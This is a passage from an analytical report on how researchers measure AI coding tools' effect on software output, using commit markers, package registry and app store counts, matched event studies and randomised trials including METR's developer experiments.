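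The index and the World of Code census also differ in their commit counts. In the census, Khosravani and Mockus found about 1.7 million Claude Code commits up to April 2026. The index had 104.9 million by late August, with 2.5 million in its latest week. Even if every week since the end of April had matched that number, about 60 million of the index's commits would date from before May. The census removes copied repositories and lacks many of the most recent commits, but it is unclear whether these differences explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

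### Why a marker count is a floor

Most errors in a marker count make it too low. Developers can switch off Claude Code's co-author line in a settings file and change the prefix that Codex gives its branches. Some tools add no marker, and squashing commits can remove one. False matches raise the count, but for well-tested markers they are few compared with the work the search misses.

Instruction files give some indication of how much AI use we miss by counting only marked commits. Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had a Claude-marked commit in the same snapshot. In the heavily used packages, the corresponding figure for all agents was 65%. In the remaining third or so, developers may have set up an agent and never used it, or used it without leaving a marker.

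GitHub's figures suggest a larger gap. In mid-August 2026, the index's six leading agents opened about 820,000 marked public pull requests a week, or 3.5 million a month. GitHub reported that agents started 110 million pull requests in September. Private repositories explain much of the difference. But if 18.5% of those pull requests were public, the same share as for contributions in 2025, agents started about 20 million public pull requests, nearly six times the index's monthly rate. Rapid growth between August and September explains part of the rest, and GitHub may recognise agents whose work has no public marker.

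The floor is unreliable for following trends because its distance below the true level changes. The marked share is roughly the share of work that involves AI multiplied by the share of that work whose authors or tools disclose it. If AI contributes to 10% of commits and 5% of those have a marker, the marked share is 0.5%. If a popular tool then starts to sign its work and disclosure rises to 50%, the marked share rises to 5%, even though AI use hasn't changed. The marked share in the heavily used packages rose by about the same amount between August 2025 and July 2026.

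A change in how a tool marks its commits can look like a change in how much developers use it. According to Amplifying, Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, then about a million a month after the company introduced attribution, and it later changed the format again. A chart of its marked commits would show a surge in adoption, although developers had already used Cursor for years. Codex briefly looked absent from the index when one of the signs used to identify it disappeared in November 2025, until Amplifying found a replacement.

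Some evidence suggests that Claude Code use actually grew in the heavily used packages. Commits with a Claude Code co-author line rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, and the repositories containing them rose from 39 to 190. Cursor's co-author lines rose only from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2, so the increase was not just developers becoming more open about AI in general. Anthropic also released two new models in February. Changes in how users configured Claude Code could have contributed, but the spread to nearly five times as many repositories fits growing use better.

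An analyst can reduce the problem by tracking each tool separately and noting when it changed how it signs its work. Bot accounts give the most stable series because users can't easily change them, but they reflect a tool's popularity rather than AI use as a whole. For example, the Copilot agent's weekly pull requests fell from about 45,000 in December 2025 to 14,000 in August 2026, while marked pull requests from other agents rose steeply. An analyst can also compare the marked share with a classifier's estimate for the same projects. If the marked share rises tenfold and the estimate hardly changes, disclosure has probably changed more than use.

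### Checking coverage against GitHub's internal data

Demirer and colleagues used public markers to identify users of autonomous agents, which work alone. They checked the results against GitHub's internal data for November 2025 and learned that they had found 24.2% of all such users. Public work accounted for 72.9% of agent use by the users they found.

The 72.9% applies only to the 24.2% of users whom the markers detected, so it overstates the share of all agent use that public traces capture. If the missed users were as active on average as the detected ones, that share would be about 18% (0.242 × 0.729). It would be higher if the missed users were less active, but it could approach 72.9% only if they hardly used agents.

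Relying on public markers would underestimate the number of developers who use autonomous agents by a factor of four. The markers are better suited to measuring how much more the identified developers produce, because they reveal most of what those developers do with agents. That measurement still requires assuming that the developers' private work changed in a similar way.

The check also covers the easiest case, autonomous agents, which usually mark their public work clearly. Most of the users the search missed therefore probably worked only in private repositories. The result is weak evidence about people who use Claude Code or Cursor in public projects with the markers turned off. These people look like non-users in the data, so an analyst who compares marked with unmarked developers in the same month will partly be comparing AI users with other AI users.

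## Counting new packages and apps, and whether they are used

Sceptics of AI coding tools argue that if AI makes developers far more productive, there should be plenty of new software. Outsiders can check this without knowing which software AI helped write, because package registries and app stores date their entries.

### The missing software

Judge (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, named the argument after software made in bulk with little care. He was an early user of AI tools but began to doubt them after reading METR's experiment, in which participants thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. He then compared his own work with and without AI and found that he was a median of 21% slower with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and he estimated that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping at all. But he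 argued that the data would already have shown an effect if AI had doubled his speed.

Because developers judge their own speed badly, he looked at the total number of new software releases instead. The charts he collected were "flat at best" and showed no sign of when programmers had started using AI. He asked where the "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", a large store for PC games, were, and concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

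A flat chart is evidence against a large uplift only if developers publish the extra software they make and the chart covers a period when the tools worked well. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, which was when he thought the tools had become useful. Later counts support his objection. Santo (2026), in *The shovelware cometh*, had found the question compelling in September 2025, but by February 2026 he thought the flood of new software had begun.

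### Python packages, and packages about AI

Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), in *So where are all the AI apps?*, ran the test on PyPI for the company Answer.AI. They stated the test's main assumption, that people will make more software if it gets cheaper to make. In March 2026, they reported no such increase. The number of new packages had ranged from roughly 5,000 to 15,000 a month for years, with no visible change after ChatGPT's launch. A few months stood out, which they attributed to floods of spam and malware.

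Anyone can upload a trivial package, so they also looked at packages that people use. They took the 15,000 packages with the most downloads in December 2025 and grouped them by the year of their first upload. They counted each package's releases, excluding test versions, in successive twelve-month periods from its first upload, and took the median for each group.

Packages born in 2014 had a median of 6 releases in their first year, those born in 2019 had 10, and those born after ChatGPT's launch had 13. The rise began too early for AI to have started it. Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggest that automated testing and publishing services such as GitHub Actions explain the rise equally well. Packages also receive fewer releases as they age, and that pattern did not change after ChatGPT, so developers were not using AI to keep releasing updates to older packages.

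The result changed when packages about AI were separated from the rest. GPT-5.2, a language model, sorted the packages by their descriptions and matched the study's own labels on 93 of 100 packages. Packages about AI that appeared in 2023 had a median of 20 releases in their first year, almost twice as many as other packages of the same age. After ChatGPT, packages about AI in the more downloaded half of the sample reached 21 to 26 releases per year, while the others in that half stayed at about 10. In the less downloaded half, the release rate of packages about AI rose much less.

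Gallagher and Dimmendaal offer two explanations, and say their data can't show which matters more. The first is that people who build AI tools may be the best at using them, but skill alone should have lifted the less popular AI packages too. The second is that investors have invested heavily in AI, and a developer with more paid hours publishes more releases without getting any faster. The sample fits this second explanation, since it contains 185 AI packages and 1,211 others from 2021, but 423 AI packages and 727 others from 2024.

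Money is the more likely explanation for the gap, at least among the early packages. The gap already existed for packages created in 2023, when programmers had only autocomplete and chatbots, which developers of other software could also use. A third possible explanation is that a package that connects to AI models needs a new release whenever a model company changes its service.

For newer packages, heavy use of AI is a more plausible cause. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined MCP servers, small programs that give AI agents access to tools such as databases. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month of commits rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Any effect of AI on developers' output should therefore appear early in software about AI.

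Answer.AI's sampling may also exaggerate the trend. A package from 2014 qualified if people still downloaded it eleven years later, but one from 2024 had to become popular within two years. Packages that catch on so quickly probably have unusually busy developers. This would raise the recent medians even if AI had no effect, though it doesn't explain why the medians for packages that aren't about AI rose so little.

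An April 2026 update reported that developers had created more than 25,000 packages on PyPI in March, nearly double the figure for March 2025. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, about 11,000 a month. The update weakens the claim that package creation had not risen, but it does not affect the finding about release frequency, which concerns packages that already had users.

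### Growth in other registries

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, followed new packages through September 2026 on PyPI and three other registries: crates.io for the language Rust, RubyGems for Ruby and Packagist for PHP. They extended the kind of trend line an analyst fits to GitHub's totals by letting it bend twice:

log(yₜ) = a + b·t + [c₁ + d₁·(t − t₁)] + [c₂ + d₂·(t − t₂)] + sₘ + eₜ

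yₜ is the number of new packages in month t, and the terms outside the brackets mean the same as in the GitHub equation. The first bracket applies only from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, and the second only from February 2025, when coding agents arrived. In each bracket, c is a one-off jump and d is a lasting change in the growth rate.

The table gives the two changes in growth, d₁ and d₂, in log points a year. An extra 18 log points multiplies each year's growth factor by about 1.2, and an extra 120 multiplies it by about 3.3. The last column gives the best-fitting date for the second bend, tested monthly from August 2024 to August 2025. The first three rows leave out packages that look abandoned or fake. Packagist publishes only additions minus removals.

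| Registry | Change after ChatGPT | Change after coding agents | Both together | Best-fitting date of second bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | −15.5 | +17.9 | +2.4 | August 2024 |
| crates.io | −19.3 | +119.6 | +100.3 | August 2025 |
| RubyGems | +10.4 | +84.9 | +95.3 | May 2025 |
| Packagist | −5.8 | +55.1 | +49.3 | August 2025 |

PyPI is the weakest case, though both sides of the argument watch it most closely. Its growth slowed after ChatGPT and then recovered to about its old rate. The unfiltered counts show the same pattern, with new packages growing by an average of 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% a year from then until February 2025, and 23% a year since. The best estimate of the recovery's date is also before coding agents existed. An average of 23% a year is hard to reconcile with a lasting doubling, so March 2026 was probably an exceptional month.

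The other three registries grew much faster than they had before 2022. On crates.io and Packagist, the best-fitting date for this change was the latest one tested, so the change may have come later.

The number of packages published each month rose on npm, the JavaScript registry. *AI Has Taken Over Open Source* (Staltz, 2026) reports about 40,000 a month until January 2026 and about 100,000 by May. The data comes from Staltz's employer, Socket, a security company that copies packages within minutes of publication. Socket sells automated package scanning and gains from alarm about the increase, but its data is unusually complete and includes packages that npm later deletes.

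Staltz looked for signs of AI in the packages' README files, which explain what each package does, by checking for em dashes, which language models use often. The share of new packages with an em dash in the README rose from about 5% to about 30%, or from roughly 2,000 packages a month to 30,000. Those packages make up nearly half of the growth. AI's part in the growth could be smaller, because an em dash only makes it likely that AI wrote the README, not that it helped write the package. It could also be larger, because plenty of AI-written text has no em dash.

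Updates have grown more slowly than new packages, at least on PyPI. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (rushter, 2026) found 30% more new versions a week in May 2026 than in 2025, across both old and new packages.

### Filtering out spam, malware and abandoned packages

Raw counts include a lot of software that isn't useful. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) found that 29.3% of the packages on PyPI had only ever had one version. Some of these are finished and need no changes, but many are probably experiments that their makers quickly abandoned. Analysts therefore count only software that meets a minimum standard, and their choice of standard can create or hide a trend.

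Staltz's other npm chart counts only packages that now have at least 100 downloads a week, grouped by the month they were created. The count rises to about 3,000 a month by mid-2025 and then passes 10,000. Suppose developers created 10,000 packages in March 2016 and another 10,000 in March 2026, and 2,000 from each month soon reached 100 downloads a week. If three quarters of those 2,000 packages from 2016 have since fallen below that level, the chart would show 500 packages for 2016 and 2,000 for 2026. That is a fourfold rise, even though both months had the same number of new packages and the same number of early successes.

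The opposite error is also possible, because a good package published last month may not have many users yet. To avoid both errors, an analyst can measure every package at the same age, for example by its downloads in the eighth week after publication. For npm, the unfiltered count also more than doubled, and that count doesn't depend on current downloads. The recent surge is therefore real, but Staltz's comparison with the boom of 2013 to 2016 is much less reliable.

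Malo and colleagues used a different filter for each registry, and the filters affect measured growth differently. A PyPI project counted if it had a second release within 90 days, which treats old and new projects alike. A Rust package counted if it had more than one version when they collected the data. Older packages have had longer to gain a second version, so this filter tends to understate recent growth, although leaving out the newest months reduces the problem. A Ruby package counted if it was still in the registry, so deletions make recent growth look too fast, as they do in GitHub's records. But without this filter, the change after coding agents on RubyGems is even larger, at 118.2 log points.

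A rule applied consistently can still become easier to satisfy, because an agent can publish a second release as easily as the first. According to rushter, the PyPI package esdd-client had 392 releases in one day in March 2026, so it would pass any test that requires repeated releases.

Download thresholds have the same weakness because machines do much of the downloading. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* forecasts that the main registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, which is over a thousand for every person on Earth. Amplifying's *npm downloads* describes a week in May 2026 when daily installs of Codex rose from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell straight back. One automated testing system that fetches a package thousands of times can cause such a jump.

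Agents add to this traffic whenever they install packages for their users. PyPI (2026) lists them among the reasons its hosting bill in July 2026 was about 69% higher than a year earlier. Staltz reports that Google searches for date pickers, the small calendars on booking forms, have fallen by about 80% since 2024, while downloads of the best-known date picker for the React web framework are rising faster than ever. Agents now choose and install it without anyone looking it up. A threshold of 100 downloads a week was therefore harder to reach in 2020 than in 2026.

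An analyst who removes every package that a malware detector flags will also remove some of the AI-written software she is trying to count. rushter, who maintains such a detector for Python, finds that AI-written packages often set it off by mistake because they use risky commands that are also common in malicious code.

### New apps and their early use

App stores are closer to what the sceptics had in mind, since people other than programmers use the products. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. Stores continually delete apps, so a list of today's apps would undercount launches in earlier years. For the two phone stores, they bought more than 300 weekly snapshots of the full catalogue and dated each app by its first appearance.

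| Store | Before coding agents | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month, 2023 to early 2025 | about 100,000 in April |
| Google Play | over 120,000 in mid-2020, falling to about 42,000 in January 2025 | about 60,000 by mid-year |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 new extensions a month in 2023 | about 13,000 by mid-year |
| SourceForge | steady | no acceleration |

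Apple's App Store provides the clearest evidence against the sceptics. Launches there held steady until Judge's data ended, then rose sharply. The Information's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* reports an 84% jump in new apps there in a single quarter. Launches on Google Play went from declining to recovering modestly, but the store removes so many apps that its figures are hard to interpret. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents. Extensions are simple programs, and Demirer and colleagues think autocomplete may have been enough to speed up their development.

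For SourceForge, the researchers had only one current list of projects. Such a list tends to exaggerate growth, so the absence of any acceleration is more convincing. They suspect that SourceForge's developers use AI less.

They then added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months. Google Play reports installs in broad ranges, Chrome reports current users, and Apple publishes neither, so they counted ratings for Apple instead. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which are often preinstalled. Total early use of new iPhone and Android apps was about the same in 2025 as in 2024. For Chrome, it fell fast, as it had been doing before agents arrived.

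A larger share of the new apps also went almost unnoticed. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The share of Android apps with fewer than 100 downloads rose a little.

More new apps than before are probably finding a small audience, even though most find none. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have brought users hardly any benefit, not even a better choice among similar apps, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The share of extensions that reached ten downloads fell from 82% to 69%, but launches rose by much more than the fifth needed for the number of such extensions to grow. On the iPhone, launches had to rise by half for the same to happen, and by April 2026 they had roughly doubled.

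### Low quality, slow discovery or private use

The simplest explanation for flat use is that the new apps aren't good. *Is building games faster really better?*, a post on the forum of the Godot game engine, finds that the number of new games on the Steam store rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. Almost all of the increase was in "limited" games, whose features Steam restricts until enough people buy and play them. This is consistent with low quality, but the newest games have also had the least time to attract enough buyers and players, and the rise began a year before coding agents.

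Developers can write a lot of software quickly without finishing it. Malo and colleagues tracked the Craft suite, a set of twelve open-source programs that aim to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. In twelve days of public work in the autumn of 2026, its contributors made 11,760 commits and built up 2.6 million lines of code. At least 61% of the commits listed AI systems as co-authors. The project's own plans rate the programs a median of 50% ready for real work, but a registry or store would count each of them as a new product.

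Slow discovery would produce the same flat totals even if the new apps were excellent. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* reports that App Store downloads grew by 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026, far less than launches. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so when launches double, the average new app gets less attention. MacStories also finds that many new developers contact it only after release, with apps that have hardly any reviews.

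Good software can take years to gain users, so three months of data can miss its success. For example, Bruno, an open-source tool for testing how programs exchange data, appeared before ChatGPT. By 2026 it had 54% as many yearly installs as its commercial rival Postman on Homebrew, a service for installing Mac software.

Better data could show which explanation is right. If discovery is the obstacle, the apps of 2025 should catch up with earlier apps by their second year, and those that find users should be rated as highly as earlier apps were. If quality is the obstacle, they should stay behind and get lower ratings. Demirer and colleagues had data on barely a year of launches from the agent era and could not tell which was right.

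Some of the missing software may never have been meant for a store. A small firm that has an agent write a stock-keeping program has no reason to publish it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could make the equivalent with coding agents. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 77.3% of the 13,338 developers who build software in-house said they made small scripts, 63.0% made tools for their own team, and only 18.6% were replacing a paid supplier. This work would show up in registries only indirectly, when private programs download public packages, and agents that reinstall the same packages make download counts a less reliable measure of it.

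US national accounts show no shift toward software that firms write for themselves. Its share of private software investment fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while the share of ready-made software rose. But statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay the developers who write it, so the figure would not change if the same staff built twice as many tools on the same salaries.

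## Separating AI's effect from other causes of growth

Most counts of commits, packages and apps have risen since coding agents arrived in early 2025, but some of that growth would have happened without AI. The simplest way to estimate AI's part is to compare projects before and after they adopt a tool, but this can greatly exaggerate the effect. Khosravani and Mockus counted commits in four projects that adopted OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The projects made 151 commits in total in the six months before adoption and 752 in the five months after, with individual increases ranging from twofold to 103-fold. The project with the 103-fold increase can have made only a handful of commits before adoption, so it had probably just begun, and new projects tend to speed up with or without AI. Khosravani and Mockus call these comparisons naive because they don't control for a project's age,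 size or number of contributors.

### Rival causes and their checks

| Rival cause | What it does to the counts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More developers | More people produce more work at the same speed | Follow the same individuals, or count each project's contributors |
| More funding | Paid developers put in more hours | Compare projects with similar backing; look for new staff or sponsors around the adoption date |
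| Activity bias | People adopt tools when they are already about to work more | Apply the same method to tools without AI; ignore the first weeks |
| Abler people adopt first | Adopters already produced more, or were improving faster | Compare each developer with her own past; check that adopters and others moved in parallel before adoption |
| Hidden AI use in the comparison group | Non-adopters speed up too, which hides part of AI's effect | Take the comparison group from before the tool existed |
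| Smaller commits | The same work produces more commits | Measure lines and files per commit |
| Wordier code | The same function takes more lines | Count completed tasks that developers defined in advance |
| Better build automation | Automatic testing and publishing let people commit and release more often | Remove bots; check whether the rise began when the project added the automation |

Funding is the hardest of these to check, because most projects publish neither their budgets nor their developers' hours. An analyst has to rely on indirect signs, such as new company email addresses among the contributors. Build automation is easier to check, since it usually leaves a dated configuration file in the repository.

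Hidden AI use is the only cause in the table that makes AI's effect look too small. Suppose AI doubles developers' output and half of the comparison group uses it undetected. The comparison group's output then rises by 50%, so adopters appear to gain only 33% (2 ÷ 1.5) instead of 100%. This problem is probably common. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that commits without any sign of AI are much larger in newer projects than in older ones. It attributes this to undetected agents, because people are unlikely to have started writing so much more code by hand.

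### How the matched event study works

Demirer and colleagues address most of these problems with a matched event study, which compares adopters with similar non-adopters in each week before and after adoption. The study follows individual developers, so an influx of new people to GitHub cannot produce the result.

They first dated when each developer adopted each kind of tool. For autocomplete, they used the start of Copilot subscriptions in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. For supervised agents, they used Microsoft's internal records of Copilot's agent mode and, for Claude Code, each developer's first commit to a CLAUDE.md file. For autonomous agents, they used the date of the first public pull request the agent made for the developer. GitHub's agent works from a bot account, so they linked each of its pull requests to a human co-author or, if there was none, to a requested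 reviewer, and then to someone assigned to the task. This identified a person for all but 0.2% of 694,407 pull requests.

They then found a control for each adopter among 5.5 million long-established accounts, leaving out anyone they knew to have adopted one of the tools. If a developer adopted Codex on September 10, 2025, the candidates were people who opened a pull request on September 10, 2024. Requiring activity on the matching day reduces activity bias, since both people are at work when the comparison starts. The researchers picked the candidate whose commits over the previous eleven weeks came closest to the adopter's, and used each control only once.

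The controls come from a year earlier because coding agents barely existed in 2024, so the controls can't have been using them in secret. Also, people who still had not adopted an agent by late 2025 may have been losing interest in programming, and comparing adopters with them would make the adopters look better. Using the same calendar date for both groups puts the December holidays in the same weeks.

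Using controls from a year earlier also has disadvantages. If build automation improved faster in 2025 than in 2024, or more developers found funding partway through the year, the estimate of AI's effect includes the difference. Developers in the 2024 control group could already use autocomplete and chatbots, so the estimates for agents measure what agents add to those older tools.

To compare people who make one commit a week with people who make a hundred, the researchers divided each person's weekly commits by her own average over the eleven weeks before adoption. The effect in week k is then

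effect(k) = average over all pairs of [adopter's commits in week k ÷ adopter's earlier average − control's commits in week k ÷ control's earlier average]

Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10, or 2.5 times her earlier average, while her control goes from 5 to 6, or 1.2 times. The difference is 1.3, so this pair contributes a gain of 130%. The method compares each person with her own past, so it doesn't count any lead the adopter always had over her control. In the eleven weeks before adoption, the commit rates of adopters and controls also moved almost exactly in parallel, so adopters were not already pulling ahead.

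An average over eleven weeks is noisy, and dividing by a noisy number pushes the result up slightly. The researchers repeated the calculation with a 52-week average, and the result changed very little.

### Effects on commits

The table gives the estimated change in weekly commits. For autonomous agents, the figure includes only commits in the agents' own pull requests, as a percentage of the developer's earlier average.

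| Tool | Week of adoption | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +87% | +61% | +40% | +36% |
| Supervised agents | +259% | +115% | +90% | +109% |
| Autonomous agents | +554% | +85% | +44% | +34% |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the last column. Developers experiment with a new tool at first, and some adopt it because a busy period has just begun. Any increase in activity from either should fade within weeks, whereas a real productivity gain should last. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) also found that commits to open-source projects surged after AI adoption and then declined. It found no reliable change in the number of pull requests that people opened or merged.

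The 34% estimate for autonomous agents has no control group, because these agents' commits are zero by definition before adoption. If an agent does work that the developer would have done herself, her own commits fall, which lowers the estimate for supervised agents, not the one for autonomous agents. The two estimates are therefore better interpreted together. About four fifths of the adopters used to estimate the 109% increase for supervised agents had adopted an autonomous agent. The researchers counted the commits these people made outside the agent's pull requests and assumed that any increase came from supervised agents.

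The long-run gain also varies by tool, from 43% for GitHub's supervised agent to 94% for Codex and 199% for Claude Code. Claude Code's larger gain may come from the tool itself or from the people who use it. Developers usually run it by typing commands in a terminal, and Demirer and colleagues suggest that it attracts more sophisticated programmers, who would gain more from any tool. Comparing each developer with her own past controls for differences in speed between developers, but not for differences in how much they gain from AI. The results therefore describe people who chose these tools in 2025 and may not apply to those who adopt later.

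Demirer and colleagues add the three long-run estimates to get a cumulative gain of about 180%. Adding them assumes that each percentage is relative to the same baseline without AI. If the people who adopted agents already used autocomplete, multiplying is more accurate and gives a gain of about 230% (1.36 × 2.43 = 3.3 times the original output). The estimates cover different people in different years, so no one has observed either total gain in a single group.

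### Why the average gain exceeds the gain in total output

Demirer and colleagues illustrate the effect of averaging percentages with two developers. One goes from 1 commit a week to 2, a gain of 100%. The other goes from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%. The average of the two gains is 55%, yet their combined output rises from 101 commits to 112, or only 11%. (The paper gives 5% because it divides the average increase of 5.5 commits by the combined output of 101, not by the average output of 50.5.)

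The real data have the same pattern. The researchers divided developers into four equal groups by their activity before adoption and found much larger percentage gains among the least active. The last column below roughly estimates the gain in total commits, weighting each group's gain by its average weekly commits.

| Tool | Least active quarter | Second | Third | Most active quarter | Gain in total commits |
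|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 85% | 26% | 21% | 21% | about 23% |
| Supervised agents | 217% | 113% | 79% | 62% | about 70% |
| Autonomous agents | 105% | 35% | 17% | 7% | about 11% |

For supervised agents, the quarters averaged 0.4, 1.5, 4.2 and 20.7 commits a week, so the weighted gain is (0.4 × 217 + 1.5 × 113 + 4.2 × 79 + 20.7 × 62) ÷ 26.8, or about 70%. Even this may be too high, because each quarter's figure is itself an average of percentages. The 109% figure describes a typical adopter's experience, but a figure closer to 70% is a better estimate of how much more code the whole group produced.

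### Testing for activity bias

If people adopt tools when they are about to work more, the method should show "gains" even from tools that have nothing to do with AI. Demirer and colleagues tested two such tools as placebos. One was GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features but no AI. Developers' commits rose by 137% in the week they subscribed, but the increase soon faded. By weeks 21 to 30 it was 14%, with a standard error of 10.9 points, so the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

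This result is less reassuring for autocomplete than for agents. The test included only 1,183 subscribers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7% to 36%. The upper end is as large as the whole long-run effect of autocomplete, so the GitHub Pro test alone can't rule out that activity bias explains that effect. A bias of that size couldn't explain the 109% effect for agents.

The second placebo is Docker, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers dated its adoption by a developer's first commit to a configuration file, as they had for Claude Code. Among almost 40,000 adopters, commits rose by 413% at first and settled at 23% above the earlier level. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as an upper limit on activity bias. Subtracting it from 109% leaves a gain of about 86% from supervised agents.

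Docker's 2025 adopters were also compared with controls from 2024, so the 23% includes any general change between the two years. Some of these adopters were probably using coding agents, which would make 23% too high an estimate of the bias. But the limit holds only if Docker adopters and AI agent adopters have similar busy periods. A developer who sets up Claude Code at the start of a year-long project would still be busy in week 30, and the placebo would not reveal that longer busy period.

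The timing of the gains is good evidence that AI caused part of them. Demirer and colleagues looked only at people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. Among Claude Code's early adopters, the gain shrank and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model hardly changed in that period, showed no later rise. A burst of enthusiasm at adoption would not explain a second rise months later, just when a better model appeared. The timing is weaker evidence about how much of the gain AI caused, because it depends on one group of users and a few weeks of data after one release.

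### Comparing projects that adopt at different dates

Other researchers study whole projects instead of individuals, which lets them check whether a project grew because more people joined. They usually compare the change in projects that adopted AI tools with the change in other projects over the same months. If adopters go from 10 contributors to 12 while the others go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is one extra contributor.

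Estimating AI's effect gets harder when projects adopt AI at different times, because a simple analysis also uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. Suppose AI raises output by 10% at first and by 30% a year later. When a late adopter gains its first 10%, an early adopter may be gaining another 20 points, so AI appears to have reduced the late adopter's output. The Sun and Abraham estimator avoids this error by estimating the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted at the same time, without using earlier adopters as the comparison, and then averaging the results.

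*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) applied this method to 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. The researchers found no significant change in the number of human contributors after a project adopted a coding agent, so extra people are unlikely to explain a large rise in activity at these projects. Review depth rose 5.3%, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as work moving from writing code to checking it.

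Newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points immediately after adoption and stayed lower. *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counted the newcomers themselves. It matched 603 adopting projects with similar non-adopters and found no significant decline in the number of newcomers who joined, nor any change in how many stayed. These results can both be true if newcomers kept arriving at the same rate while agents or established contributors did more. The difference may also partly reflect the choice of projects, because Xu and colleagues limited their main analysis to projects with a real history before adoption.

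Project studies usually take their comparison groups from the same years, so hidden AI use in those groups can shrink the estimated effect of AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) partly addresses this by separating projects that already showed signs of AI tools from those that didn't.

### Randomised trials

Assigning AI at random avoids bias from who chooses to adopt it and when. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a random subset got AI autocomplete. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points.

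Demirer and colleagues cite this result as support for their 36% estimate. The support is weak because the trials measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, and the event study's estimate for pull requests is only 11%. The trials' 95% confidence interval, about 6% to 46%, includes both estimates.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial of early coding agents with 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, developers could not raise their measured productivity by using AI to split work into smaller pieces or write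 longer code.

When the developers could use AI, mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, they took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this. Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and their estimate was almost the same afterward.

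Becker and colleagues think the developers' familiarity with their code contributed to the slowdown, because AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could still speed people up considerably.

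The trial also revealed a weakness in one check on commit counts. Developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. Demirer and colleagues found that average lines per commit did not fall after adoption, and concluded that developers were not splitting their work into smaller commits. But if the same job takes 47% more lines with AI, a commit of unchanged length contains about a third less work. Developers may also have done more than the task required, which would explain some of the extra lines, so the size of this error is uncertain.

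### METR's follow-up and the selection problem

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

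METR considers these numbers an unreliable measure of AI's effect, because developers had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

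For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and saves 5% on the other six, cutting the total from 100 hours to 77, a saving of 23%. If she keeps three of the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 11%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 6% in METR's data. To see how much selection could lower the estimate, it gives more weight to the kinds of task and developer that seemed to benefit most, and gets 20%. It uses values chosen to favour a high speedup and does not present 20% as a best guess. This reweighting also can't account for developers who never joined the experiment.

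Some task times in the trial were also unreliable, because some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another and could not say how long either had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration". That conclusion depends more on the likely direction of the bias and on what developers said in interviews than on the measured times.

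METR is now changing the design and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign AI access by developer instead of by task. Developers could then no longer choose which tasks to withhold, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part.

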